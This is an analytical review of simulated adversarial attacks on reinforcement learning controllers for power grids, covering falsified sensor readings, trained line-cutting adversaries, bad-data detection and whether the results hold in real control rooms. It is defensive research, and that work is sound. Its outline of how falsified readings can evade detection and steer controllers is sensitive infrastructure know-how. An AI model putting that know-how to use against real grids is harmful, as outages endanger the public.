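# Do simulated attacks on reinforcement learning grid controllers hold for real power systems?

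## What does it mean for a simulated attack on a grid controller to hold in the field?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its decision rule to raise later scores. Power engineers have studied such programs as controllers for electricity grids, where growing shares of wind and solar power make flows harder to predict. Most of this work is done in simulation, as is a smaller body of work on attacks. In the attack studies, researchers falsify some of the measurements that a trained controller receives, or open a few of the power lines it manages, and record how the simulated grid overloads or collapses.

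The result of a simulated attack describes how a piece of software behaves. To apply it to a working grid, we need to know what the software computes, what equipment and people stand between a controller and a real power line, and what it takes for an experimental result to generalise.

### A controller that relieves an overload

A transmission grid carries power over long distances at 100,000 to 765,000 volts. Its operators must keep every line below its thermal limit, hold voltages in range and match generation to demand. They cannot send power from a chosen generator to a chosen customer, because power divides among the available lines according to the laws of physics. When one line goes out of service, its share moves onto the others and may push one of them over its limit. An overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground.

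Operators can respond by changing the output of generators, which costs money. They can also change the layout of the network at almost no cost, either by switching a line in or out or by splitting a substation, which means moving some of its connections from one busbar (the conductor that joins them) to another (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). One benchmark grid with 59 lines offers 66,918 substation actions, according to *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023). This large number of options is a large part of the case for a learned controller, usually called an agent, whose decision rule comes from reinforcement learning and not from a programmer.

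*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a small example. A line drops out, and a neighbouring line carries too much power. The controller moves another line from one busbar to the other inside a substation, which changes the flows and brings the overloaded line back within its limit.

The observation is the set of numbers the controller receives. The agent in *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020) receives 324, including the power and voltage at 5 generators and 11 loads, the flows at both ends of 20 lines, the loading of each line, and the number of time steps for which any line has been over its limit. The policy is the trained function that turns those numbers into a decision. Here it is a small neural network with two hidden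 layers that gives a probability to each available action. The action is the switching command. The reward is the score, which here rises as the lines gain spare capacity and stops accumulating once the grid fails.

Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards,

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive time steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. J contains no term that penalises very different actions on nearly identical observations. A policy can score well in training and still switch from a good action to a bad one when a few readings move slightly, and attackers look for exactly those places.

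The same four terms apply to learned controllers that do volt-var control. These controllers adjust transformer taps, capacitors, batteries and inverters to keep voltages in range on the local lines that feed homes and businesses.

### What the simulator computes and what a control room adds

The basic calculation, called the power flow, uses generation, demand and the layout of the network to find the steady voltages and the flow on every line. Grid2Op, the open-source package that the French transmission operator RTE provides for its Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, presents the grid to the controller at five-minute intervals. The simulator solves one power flow, the controller acts, and the simulator solves the next. This is quasi-static simulation, a series of snapshots with nothing computed between them. A dynamic simulation follows frequency, voltage and the behaviour of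 machines through fractions of a second, so it can show a generator falling out of step two seconds after a line opens, which a quasi-static simulation cannot.

Real grids also have protection, the relays and other schemes that automatically disconnect equipment or load when a limit is crossed. According to its documentation, Grid2Op emulates "some" protections that the underlying solver does not. The main one disconnects a line that has been overloaded for too long.

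Substation measurements pass through other systems before they inform a decision. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects the measurements and sends commands. The control-room software that uses the measurements is called the energy management system (EMS). Its central step is state estimation, which fits one consistent state of the grid to many redundant measurements. For instance, the flow at one end of a line has to match the flow at the other end minus the losses. Bad-data detection flags the readings that do not fit. Agents in the benchmark skip all of this. They can read the entire state of the network at each step, including a demand forecast for the next step, as *PowRL* (2022) notes.

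Once operators have a consistent picture of the grid's state, they check for N-1 security, the rule that the loss of any single element must not cause further failures. In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020), Omnes, Marot and Donnot of RTE credit this rule with much of the historical reliability of power systems. After a loss, the grid may fall short of N-1 security for a while, and operators must restore it as soon as reasonably practicable, according to the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*. Operators also need good data to check it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* found that the regional coordinator MISO could not analyse the effects of further losses on 14 August 2003 because it had no effective state estimator for most of three hours before the blackout in the United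 States and Canada.

The benchmark's default rules are looser, and van der Sar and colleagues describe them as an "N-0" setting, in which the controller need not prepare for the loss of any component. An agent trained that way may leave the grid in a state that a real operator would already have corrected. An attack that disconnects a line then does more damage than it would on a grid with its safety margins intact.

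### Falsified readings and opened lines

An observation attack alters the measurements that the controller reads, but not the physical grid. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, built one as a software layer between the simulator and the controller. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, of size at most ε, to the true measurements s. The attacker chooses δ so that the controller's policy π gives an action π(s + δ) as far as possible from π(s), the action it would give without the attack. In their voltage-control tests, ε is 0.05 on normalised measurements, or roughly 5 percent.

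The attacker needs only to query the policy, not to see its inner workings. The attack program raises and lowers each measurement slightly and compares the results to find which way to falsify it. The simulator still computes from the true state s, so any harm must come through the controller's action. In one six-bus case, the falsified readings led the agent to charge a battery at peak load, which overloaded a line. Researchers still use this basic design. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), for example, perturbs the inputs of a learned voltage controller in a simulated network with 20 solar installations.

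A line-disconnection attack physically opens power lines in the simulated grid while the controller receives true measurements. Pan and colleagues train a second agent to carry out the attack, and its reward is the negative of the controller's. In their white-box version, the attacker has the controller's policy parameters. In their black-box version, it practises on a substitute before attacking the actual target. Omnes and colleagues use a simpler opponent that opens one of ten chosen lines at random, favouring heavily loaded ones, at most once a day and for four hours. They set such limits because an opponent free to cut a line at every step would create an unrealistic problem that probably has no solution.

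When an observation attack causes a blackout in the simulator, the damage comes from the controller's actions, but after a line-disconnection attack, part of the damage may come from losing the line, which would have strained the grid under any controller.

Both experiments can also be read as reliability tests, which don't require an explanation of how an attacker got in. Storms also open lines, and the RTE opponent is there to train agents for N-1 security. Chen, Arnold and colleagues point out that their perturbation can represent the worst case of measurement noise or estimation error. But a reliability test requires an estimate of how often the worst case occurs naturally, and random noise of the same size did much less harm in most of their tests.

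### Internal and external validity

The terms for discussing whether a result generalises come from educational and social research. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) distinguished internal from external validity. A result has internal validity if the treatment made a difference "in this specific experimental instance". Its external validity concerns the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the effect generalises.

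In an attack experiment, the attack is the treatment, and internal validity means that the attack caused the failure. Simulation is very good for testing this because researchers can run the same controller through the same week of demand with and without the attack. They can also add a run with random noise of equal size to rule out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have caused the failure. External validity means that the result also holds for other controllers and grids (populations), in a control room instead of a simulator (setting), for an attacker with different access (treatment), and when harm is measured by customers without power instead of lost reward (measurement).

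Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) refine the scheme in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, arguing that validity is a property of inferences, not of designs. One experiment can support a modest inference but not an ambitious one, so it makes little sense to call simulated attacks themselves valid or invalid. They also warn against equating internal validity with the laboratory and external validity with the field. A trial on one real feeder is a field test, but its result may not carry over to another feeder.

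They also distinguish construct validity, which is whether the thing in the experiment deserves the general term the researcher gives it. For example, the competition rules end the game when any load or generator becomes isolated from the network. Papers then report the number of survival steps, the simulated time steps before that point, as time to blackout. A grid operator would not call the loss of one load a blackout.

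Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright, quoted in Collins's *Validity*, observe that external validity may require only that the causal connection reappears, or also that the effect is the same size. For grids, the weaker version seems far easier to defend. Falsified data may well be able to push learned controllers into harmful actions on many networks. Chen, Arnold and colleagues report that such data made one topology agent lose more than 75 percent of its reward, but that figure is specific to one agent and one scoring rule.

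### Five links from access to outage

For an attack on a controller's measurements to cause harm in the field, five things have to happen in order.

1. The attacker gains access to the sensors, the communication network or the software. Experiments assume this. Chen, Arnold and colleagues argue that it is realistic, citing reports that attackers can compromise sensing networks, but their own tests begin after the break-in.
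2. The altered data reach the controller. Experiments assume this as well, usually by keeping the perturbation small and treating small as undetectable. The inference is weak, because bad-data detection looks for inconsistency between readings. A small change to a single flow might stand out, while a larger change spread consistently over many readings might pass.
3. The controller acts wrongly. Experiments test this directly, and it is what they do best.
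4. Nothing blocks the action. Experiments mostly assume this. The benchmark enforces a few rules, such as one substation action per step and a waiting time before the next change, but no human operator has to approve the command. Some competition agents simulate their candidate actions before they choose one, which is a partial check.
5. The grid is harmed. Experiments test a simulated version, with whatever physics and protection the simulator includes.

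For a line-disconnection attack the second link changes: the attacker needs a command that opens a breaker, and no false data at all.

The probability that an attempted attack causes harm is the product of p₁ to p₅, the probabilities of the links, each conditional on the earlier links holding. A typical experiment measures p₃ together with a simulated p₅ and sets p₁, p₂ and p₄ to 1, the maximum, which can only overstate the danger. The simulated p₅ may be too high, because automatic controls missing from the simulator might contain the damage, or too low, because missing relays might trip more lines and spread it. The experimental attacker may also be weaker than a real one, who isn't limited to one line a day. The simulation's omissions therefore don't by themselves show that the real danger is lower.

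### Three claims that need different evidence

Much of the disagreement over these experiments comes from running together claims of very different strength.

The most modest claim is that this policy is sensitive to its inputs, which requires only the third link. Someone with a log of measurements and query access to the policy could establish this without simulating a grid, and a well-controlled attack experiment settles it for the policy tested. Even then, the sensitivity may be uneven. In the 39-bus voltage task of Chen, Arnold and colleagues, the attack hardly changed the power commands at two of the generator buses.

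A stronger claim is that policies of this kind are sensitive to small input changes. The evidence is that attacks have worked on many different agents, trained with several algorithms for both voltage and topology tasks, including three competition winners attacked by Pan and colleagues. Outside power systems, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites early findings that learned policies can be highly sensitive to such changes, and adds that the effects compound because each wrong action alters the situation in which the next decision is made. The main reservation is that these attacks targeted research agents, whereas operators generally keep poorly trained policies off real grids for safety reasons, as Chen, Qu and colleagues (2022) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Selective Key Applications in Power Systems*. A controller that passed a utility's own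 vetting might be more robust, but that vetting might not have included adversarial tests.

The claim that a real grid would suffer an outage requires all five links to hold on a particular network. Most of the evidence for it lies outside machine learning, in network security, estimator settings, operating procedures and relay behaviour. A utility could break the chain at the fourth link, for example by requiring an operator to approve each switching action after an independent check, without changing the policy's sensitivity. Conversely, a policy with a proven bound on its response to small perturbations offers no protection against an attacker who can open the breakers directly.

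## What did attacks on the controllers' measurements achieve in simulation?

In simulation, falsified readings have made learned controllers worse at regulating voltage, switching substations and running household batteries. The losses range from a few percent of one building's electricity use to a roughly 45-fold increase in one voltage agent's average penalty, which had started close to zero. They depend on the agent, the size of the falsification and the metric the researchers chose. These are all observation attacks, unlike Pan and colleagues' line-disconnection attacks.

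### Voltage and topology agents in 2021

Chen, Arnold and colleagues ran their voltage tests in Gym-ANM, an open-source simulator in which a controller sets the output of generators, inverters and batteries. They used a toy network of six buses (the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet) with synthetic demand, and the IEEE 39-bus test network with recorded demand data. On each network they trained one agent with PPO and one with A2C, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The attacker could query the policy and see the agent's readings, but had no model of the grid. The reward was a weighted sum of penalties for energy losses, overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits, so a reward closer to zero is better. There was a large extra penalty if the power flow had no solution.

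Over 200 test samples on the 39-bus network, the attack lowered the PPO agent's mean reward from −2.91 ± 1.1 to −15.44 ± 12.5, and the A2C agent's from −1.42 ± 1.0 to −8.21 ± 6.1. A conventional controller lost much less reward in the same tests.

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, and they grew along with the losses. A sample one standard deviation better than the PPO agent's average under attack scores −2.94, almost exactly the agent's average without an attack. So the attack probably lowered scores a lot on some samples and very little on others. If the 200 samples are independent, the uncertainty in the attacked PPO agent's average (its standard error) is the standard deviation divided by √200, or about 0.9. The average fell by 12.5, fourteen times that, which is too large a drop to be explained by the choice of test samples.

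Oddly, random noise added to the readings raised the PPO agent's average on this network from −2.91 to −1.72, a gain of about eight standard errors by the same arithmetic. The agent had probably not learned a very good policy, or else the two sets of samples differed in difficulty. Chen and colleagues used three random seeds, so we also learn little about how much the loss would vary across many training runs of the same kind of agent.

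In one of the six-bus tests, random noise did about half as much damage to the PPO agent as an attack of the same size. The agent scored −0.13 on true readings, −3.11 with noise and −5.91 under attack. The A2C agent's results were closer to what one would expect, with noise doing much less damage than the attack. It scored −0.31 on true readings, −0.76 with noise and −3.06 under attack.

The 5 percent bound is ambiguous. The attack algorithm limits each reading separately, but when discussing the results, Chen and colleagues describe the 5 percent as an L2 distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. If a controller has 100 readings and the attacker moves each by 0.05, the L2 distance is 0.5, ten times the stated figure.

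Another attack aimed more specifically to push the flow on one chosen line towards its limit. On average the flow stayed inside the limit by 0.03 or 0.04 in the paper's units, but the standard deviations were 0.07 to 0.09, so a sizeable share of samples probably went over. In the six-bus case where the agent charged a battery at peak load, the line was over its limit for more than 8 of 24 hours, which is the paper's only figure in hours.

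For the topology task, Chen and colleagues used the Learning to Run a Power Network benchmark (L2RPN) and trained an agent that estimates the long-run value of each switching action and takes the one with the highest estimate. The attack reduced its accumulated reward by 79 percent, from 202.38 ± 180.94 to 42.14 ± 56.27. The agent performed unevenly even before the attack, with a standard deviation nearly as large as its mean reward, and it failed after about 18 steps on average. Random noise gave 168.8 ± 366.0, a spread so wide that the result is statistically hard to distinguish from no effect. Chen and colleagues attribute the agent's sensitivity to its value estimates, which were so close together for its best few actions that a small change in the readings could reorder them.

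*Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) studied topology agents under both data perturbations and cyber-attack. These agents were also deep Q-networks, which rank actions by estimated value. According to Chen and colleagues, though, the attack works only when the attacker can fully exploit the network's weights. The two results support each other on the weakness of such agents, since an attacker can easily reverse the ranking of two actions with similar estimated values, whether by computing the necessary change from the weights or by finding it through queries.

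### Volt-var control, and training against the attack

Chen and colleagues tested agents that had not been trained to withstand false data. Later work on volt-var control has concentrated on training agents to do so. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System* (2024) treats ordinary uncertainty about power injections as if an adversary had altered the agent's observations. It sets the range of possible alterations by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to calculate an interval meant to contain the true value with a chosen frequency. The size of the alterations therefore comes from data, whereas most attack studies pick a round number.

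In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (March 2026), Chung and Zhang attacked an undefended agent and then trained defended ones. They used PowerGym, a volt-var simulator, and the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard model of a local network. The agent chose its settings hourly for one simulated day. The attacker had full access to the agent's neural network but could alter only the voltage readings, each by up to 0.1.

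That bound is large. Engineers usually express voltages in per-unit, where 1.0 is the nominal value, and this study permits values from 0.95 to 1.05. If the 0.1 is in those units, as the notation suggests, the attacker can make a bus at nominal voltage appear twice as far from nominal as the limit allows. Chung and Zhang chose the figure to challenge the agent "without causing unrealistic states", but a controller that treats such a reading as accurate would probably react strongly.

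One attack computed its falsified measurements in a single step, and another refined them over 20 rounds. Over 50 test days with true readings, the undefended agent had a mean reward of −7.11 and 650 voltage violations. The single-step attack lowered the mean reward to −23.34 and raised the violations to 3,000. The refined attack lowered the reward less, to −19.96, but caused more violations, at 5,437.

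Chung and Zhang attribute the extra violations to the refined attack's closer fit to the agent's value estimates. The reward may have moved the other way because it combines voltage penalties with power losses and the cost of operating equipment. An attack that causes a lot of unnecessary switching can lower the reward without pushing as many buses out of the voltage range. Someone who compared the attacks only by reward would choose the wrong one to defend against first.

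The defended agents did far better than the undefended one. The agent trained against the refined attack had no violations under either attack, with rewards of −8.49 and −9.16. The agent trained against the single-step attack had no violations under that attack but 257 under the refined one. Even on true readings, both defended agents earned higher rewards than the undefended agent, at −6.73 and −6.88 compared with −7.11.

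The tests used the same two kinds of attack, with the same bound, as the training, so I would not read the zero as immunity. The better scores on true readings also suggest that the undefended agent was a weak baseline. It had learned more slowly than the others and left buses outside their limits 650 times even with no attacker, so some of the improvement may come from better training.

### A household battery

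A third group of controllers manages demand response, in which customers or their equipment change when they use electricity to suit the grid. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) attacked agents that charge and discharge one building's battery. They used CityLearn, a simulator driven by recorded weather, solar and household data from California. They scored electricity use relative to the same building without a learned controller, so a score of 1.0 means the agent saves nothing. Without an attack, an agent that picks from 20 fixed charging levels scored 0.88.

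Attacks that aimed only to change this agent's decisions succeeded at about 99 percent of time steps. Electricity use rose only to 0.91 or 0.93, depending on the attack, so the building still did better than with no learned controller. Most of the changed decisions were close to the originals, and charging a battery slightly too fast for an hour has very little effect. A high rate of changed actions is good evidence that a policy is sensitive to its inputs, but those changes may do almost no harm.

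At the other extreme, an attack that steered the agent to the worst available action at every step took consumption to 3.27 and increased ramping (the change in demand from one step to the next) to about sixteen times its normal level. It also altered the temperature readings by several degrees at each step, which made the tampering obvious.

Broda-Milian and colleagues then tried an intermediate attack, which aims only to reverse the battery's direction, so that it charges when it should discharge, regardless of the exact level. They limited the change to each reading to 0.05 on its normalised scale. An agent with a continuous range of actions, trained with the SAC algorithm, reversed direction at 95.7 percent of time steps, and its electricity use rose to 1.24. The agent with fixed levels reversed direction at 26.1 percent of time steps, and its electricity use reached 0.96.

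The contrast could have come from the training algorithm, so they also trained a continuous agent with PPO, the algorithm used for the fixed-level agent. Under a milder version of the attack, its consumption score rose by 0.104, compared with 0.085 for SAC and 0.025 for the fixed-level agent. The range of permitted actions therefore seems to account for most of the difference. The fixed-level agent performed nearly as well as SAC on true readings, so it gained robustness with little loss of performance.

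This study also tested whether the falsified data would stand out, which earlier work on attacks against learned energy controllers had mostly not examined. For the milder attack, the researchers lowered the bound to 0.03, left the clock and solar readings unchanged and kept every value within its possible range. The last restriction alone removed more than a third of the effect. A statistical test that compares two sets of readings could not distinguish the falsified set from the real one, but the same test clearly separated them when applied to the changes from one hour to the next.

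Whether the attacks went undetected depended on which property of the data the defender checked. The defender in this test had the true readings for comparison, but a utility would have only historical data. The test also looked at a whole year of observations at once, while an attacker might need only a few well-timed hours.

They also attacked without access to the agent's weights, by training an imitation of the agent on its past observations and actions. Against the fixed-level agent, the falsification then had to reach about 0.13 before it wiped out the electricity saving, compared with about 0.06 for SAC. Random noise had no significant effect even at 0.2. Larger falsifications are easier to detect, and the researchers found that anything above 0.03 was statistically detectable in CityLearn.

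Broda-Milian and colleagues viewed adversarial training less favorably than Chung and Zhang did. It reduced the damage from every attack they tried, but the hardened agent used enough extra electricity in normal operation that they do not generally recommend it against attackers with full access in this setting. The two studies differ in task, algorithm and training method, so their results don't directly contradict each other. I suspect that adversarial training noticeably worsens normal operation only when the undefended agent already performs well.

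### Voltage control with many agents

On a feeder with many solar inverters, each inverter can have its own learned controller that sees only nearby measurements. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) includes three voltage-control tasks of this kind among its 18 tasks. They use 6 agents on a 33-bus network, 22 on a 141-bus network and 38 on a 322-bus network. The other 15 tasks involve robot hands, drones and road traffic.

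The researchers falsified the observations of all agents by up to 0.1, or of a single agent by up to 0.2. They used random noise, attacks computed step by step with full access to the policy, and attacks that a second agent had learned for their long-run effect. They defined robustness as the reward during the disturbance, and resilience as the reward the agents collect when they start from the disturbed state with no further interference. Few attack studies measure resilience, which is important for a grid because a day of bad voltage is worse than ten minutes of it.

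The main results pool all 18 tasks and do not include a separate figure for voltage. Across the tasks, robustness to small errors in every agent's readings did not predict robustness to large errors in one agent's readings. A feeder controller that tolerates ordinary sensor error everywhere might therefore still fail when an attacker takes over a single inverter's data.

In 9 of the 18 tasks, training settings such as the learning rate affected performance and robustness more than the choice of algorithm did, and tuning them raised robustness by 34.78 percent on average. The 2021 results therefore may not show how robust PPO and A2C are in general, because the same algorithms might have been more or less robust with other settings.

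### Emergency control and the gap at fast timescales

Emergency control is the last set of measures available before a grid loses stability, such as disconnecting some customers to keep power on for the rest. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Emergency Control*, Wan and colleagues (2022) attacked learned controllers for this task on the IEEE reliability test system, a standard model for studies of supply reliability. They considered attackers with and without access to the controller's internals, and concluded that security risks "indeed exist" in state-of-the-art models. They also report that the attacks were stealthy and transferable, meaning that falsified data built against one model could work on another, so an attacker would not need to obtain the exact controller.

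Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Constrained Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based SCOPF*, studied the slower task of security-constrained optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest generator settings that still meet a security rule such as N-1. Adding physical constraints makes sense for any of these attacks. The review *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) points out that voltage measurements constrain one another, and describes attacks on power-system models that keep the falsified values consistent with those constraints. An attack that ignores them can falsify measurements more freely in the simulator than it could against bad-data detection.

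Frequency control has the least evidence. The review lists it among the tasks to which researchers have applied reinforcement learning, and Chen and colleagues give a node's frequency as an example of what an attacker might steer, but they tested only voltage and topology. The closest related work concerns inverter-based microgrids. According to *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Wang and Pal (2023) used a learning agent to find the smallest change in the inverters' droop gains (the settings that govern how strongly they respond) that would destabilise the system. That attack can cause real instability, but it alters settings inside the equipment rather than a learned controller's readings.

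### The results side by side

The similar-looking bounds in the table below are not equivalent, because each study normalises its measurements differently. Even within one study, the same bound can allow very different changes to different readings. When Broda-Milian and colleagues applied one bound to every reading in CityLearn, the changes to solar generation and net consumption were many times larger than the true values, so they had to shrink the bound for those readings.

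| Experiment | Simulator and test network | Attacker's access | Perturbation bound | Outcome measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, voltage | Gym-ANM, 6 buses | Sees readings, queries policy | 0.05, normalised | Mean reward | PPO −0.13 to −5.91; A2C −0.31 to −3.06 |
| Chen and colleagues, voltage | Gym-ANM, IEEE 39-bus | Sees readings, queries policy | 0.05, normalised | Mean reward | PPO −2.91 to −15.44; A2C −1.42 to −8.21 |
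| Chen and colleagues, topology | L2RPN benchmark | Sees readings, queries policy | Small, norm-bounded | Accumulated reward | 202.38 to 42.14 |
| Chung and Zhang, volt-var, refined attack | PowerGym, IEEE 123-bus | Full access to policy | 0.1 on voltage readings | Mean reward; voltage violations in 50 days | −7.11 to −19.96; 650 to 5,437 |
| Broda-Milian and colleagues, battery reversal | CityLearn, one building | Full access to policy | 0.05, normalised | Electricity use (1.0 = no learned controller) | 1.24 for SAC; 0.96 for fixed levels |
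| Broda-Milian and colleagues, imitation of the agent | CityLearn, one building | Past readings and actions | About 0.13, normalised | Electricity use | Saving of fixed-level agent wiped out |
| Li and colleagues, multi-agent voltage | 33, 141 and 322 buses | Up to full access to policy | 0.1 for all agents, 0.2 for one | Reward during and after the attack | Pooled with 15 non-grid tasks |

Whether a real attacker could get the access listed in the third column is a separate question. Greater access did not always cause larger losses. Chen and colleagues' attacker had only query access and caused large losses, while an attacker with full access to the fixed-level battery agent achieved rather little.

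### Reward and physical harm

Most of the outcomes in the table are rewards, and percentage changes in reward depend on where the scoring rule puts zero, which is arbitrary. The topology agent's reward fell from 202.38 to 42.14, a loss of 79 percent. If the benchmark's designers had added a constant 1,000 points to every run, the agent would have behaved the same way under the same attack, but the loss would be 13 percent. The 228 percent drop that Chung and Zhang report for their single-step attack also depends on the zero point. Readers can use such percentages to compare two attacks on one task with one scoring rule, but not to compare a voltage agent with a topology agent.

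A mean reward also does not show what kind of failure occurred. If a power flow with no solution lowers the reward by 100 points, a mean drop of 12.5 points could come from total failure in one sample out of eight or from a moderate overload in all of them. The difference would matter a great deal to an operator. The large standard deviation in the 39-bus results suggests the first pattern, but confirming it would require knowing the weights and penalties in the reward.

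Physical measures are scarcer. Chen and colleagues write that successful attacks may lead to loss of equipment and large-scale load-shedding (deliberately cutting off customers), but they measured neither. They report frequent out-of-limit flows and voltages, but give a duration for only one case, in which a line in a six-bus network with synthetic data was over its limit for 8 hours. They do not say by how many amperes or megawatts.

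Chung and Zhang's count of voltage violations is a better physical measure. It rose from an average of 0.54 per hourly step to 4.53 under the refined attack. But a bus at 0.949 per unit adds as much to the count as a bus at 0.85, even though the first voltage would go unnoticed in most homes and the second could damage motors. Neither is a power cut, and the table doesn't give megawatts of lost supply or minutes that customers went without it.

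Broda-Milian and colleagues report physical quantities (electricity use, daily peaks and ramping), but only for a single building. They say that causing a blackout would require attacking many victims at once, or one very large consumer such as an industrial park. They cite a 2018 simulation by Soltan, Mittal and Poor in which an attacker who controlled less than 5 percent of the load on a model of the Polish grid could cause cascading failures with the right timing.

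The attack that passed the first statistical test raised the SAC agent's daily peak by about 27 percent of the peak without a learned controller. Roughly, then, the attacked buildings would need to account for about 18 percent of the load on the grid to move total demand by 5 percent. Their peaks would also all have to occur at the same time, which CityLearn cannot test because it does not model the load on the wider grid.

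## Does the damage come from the learned controller or from the stressed grid?

A line-disconnection attack weakens the grid itself, so part of the resulting drop in survival time would have happened under any controller. A better controller would have avoided the rest.

To separate the two, researchers have to repeat the attack on a different controller, either a conventional one or one that never acts. The loss specific to the learned controller is then a difference of differences:

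excess loss = (learned controller's score before − after the attack) − (conventional controller's score before − after the attack).

If the excess is near zero, the attack would have done about as much damage without any machine learning.

### One line every four hours

Pan and colleagues report the most dramatic results. Their adversary observes the state of the grid and opens one line at a time, at most once every 50 five-minute steps (a little over four hours). It can attack about a sixth of the lines, or roughly ten of the 59 on the main test grid, a 36-substation portion of the IEEE 118-bus network. The agents they attack include KAIST's, which won a Learning to Run a Power Network competition in 2020, and PARL's, which won a later one that year.

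The researchers tested each agent on ten scenarios of up to 864 steps (three days). Besides the trained adversary, which had access to the agent's policy, they tried two simpler ones. One opens a permitted line at random. The other also picks at random but favours heavily loaded lines, like the opponent that Omnes and colleagues designed. The table gives the average number of steps before the simulated blackout.

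| Agent and grid | No attack | Random | Weighted random | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 14 substations | 813 | 343 | 322 | 160 |
| KAIST, 36 substations | 738 | 55 | 44 | 35 |
| PARL, 36 substations | 864 | 104 | 155 | 7 |

Pan and colleagues warn against comparing the three tests, because each uses a different grid. Within each test, operating time fell steeply. Under the trained adversary, the KAIST agent's average on the larger grid fell from about 61 hours to three, and the PARL agent's fell from the full three days to 35 minutes. Both averages under attack are below 50 steps, so a typical run ended before the adversary could open a second line.

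### Random outages and critical lines

The random adversary uses no information about the controller, though Pan and colleagues take even its results as evidence that learned controllers are fragile. On the larger grid, the KAIST agent lost 703 steps to the trained adversary and 683 to the random one, so random outages did 97 percent as much damage. The figure was 89 percent for the PARL agent and 72 percent for the KAIST agent on the smaller grid.

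These percentages understate the effect of training the adversary, because survival time cannot fall below zero and an agent that lasts only 55 steps can lose at most 55 more. The trained adversary shortened the PARL agent's survival by a further factor of 15. Which line the attacker opens matters a lot, but a line could be a good target because of how the controller responds or because of where the line sits in the network.

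The transfer tests point towards the grid as the source of the damage. An adversary trained against the KAIST agent also cut the survival of the NANYANG agent, which took third place in the same competition, from 451 steps to 98. It cut the survival of a baseline agent called D3QN from 128 steps to 27. Pan and colleagues conclude that the adversary had learned some concept of "critical lines" rather than the quirks of one agent. This is plausible, but it weakens the case against the controllers. Attacks often transfer between models because the models share a weakness, but these agents also share a grid. A line whose loss brings down three different agents might bring down the same grid with no agent at all. The study attacked only learned agents, so its results cannot rule this out.

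The controller did make some difference. Against the same adversary, the KAIST agent lasted 18 steps and the NANYANG agent lasted 98, even though the KAIST agent was much stronger without an attack. Pan and colleagues suggest that the NANYANG agent benefits from combining two agents and using the action of whichever has the higher expected reward.

They also found lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout, and barred the adversary from opening them. That was fair to the controllers, which would have had no chance to respond, but it lowers the measured damage because a real attacker would have no reason to spare those lines. Their existence also means that a single outage can end a run on this grid whatever the controller does next. Some of them may be the only supply to one load, which would be enough to end a run because the benchmark does so when any load becomes isolated.

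### What N-1 security would change

A grid that satisfies N-1 security can lose any one line without further failures. If a single cut blacks out the simulated grid, either the grid was not secure at that moment or the controller's own switching afterwards caused a secure grid to fail. Real operators check for an insecure grid in advance. According to Omnes and colleagues, they use forecasts and simulations to anticipate the effect of losing any line in the hours ahead.

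The results for single cuts therefore probably exaggerate what the same cut would do to a grid under normal operating rules. The N-1 rule gives less protection against an attacker who opens several lines at once, or who attacks again before operators have restored the margin. Omnes and colleagues also say that N-1 security is becoming harder to maintain, because ageing grids are running closer to their limits and operators lack the computing time to study every possible outage at shorter intervals.

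In the same paper, the researchers measured how well prepared the simulated grid was to lose a line. At every step of 24 week-long scenarios, they simulated the loss of each of the ten attackable lines and checked whether anything became overloaded before the controller could respond. They combined the results into a score that gives 95 percent of the weight to the worst fifth of the lines, so two dangerous lines out of the ten are enough to push it almost to its minimum.

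The agent rl_agnet, from a competition that included line-cutting attacks, kept the grid better prepared for line outages than the other controllers did in almost every scenario. For each of the ten lines, an outage was less likely to cause an overload under rl_agnet than under a simple baseline. But binbinchen, another agent that scored well in that competition, kept the grid hardly better prepared than the baseline did. In several weeks of heavy demand, no controller kept the grid robust for long.

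The controller's role is hard to separate from the grid's because a learned controller partly determines how stressed the grid is when the attack comes. Some of the network's apparent fragility may therefore result from the controller's earlier switching. In a control room, the operators' security check might catch that fragility before an attacker could use it.

### The same outages under simpler controllers

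Omnes and colleagues come closer to including the necessary control group. They ran four learned agents and two baselines in two competition environments, one with their opponent and one without, and report that the opponent was the only major difference between the environments. One baseline never acts. They do not describe the other, reco_powerline, but its name suggests that it reconnects lines by rule.

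| Controller | Background | No opponent | With opponent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | Learned, competition with opponent | 71.21 | 61.05 | −10.16 |
| binbinchen | Learned, competition with opponent | 63.97 | 52.42 | −11.55 |
| lujixiang | Learned, competition with opponent | 73.73 | 45.00 | −28.73 |
| zenghsh3 | Learned, competition without opponent | 58.21 | 19.10 | −39.11 |
| reco_powerline | Baseline | 25.75 | 10.76 | −14.99 |
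| do_nothing | Baseline | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

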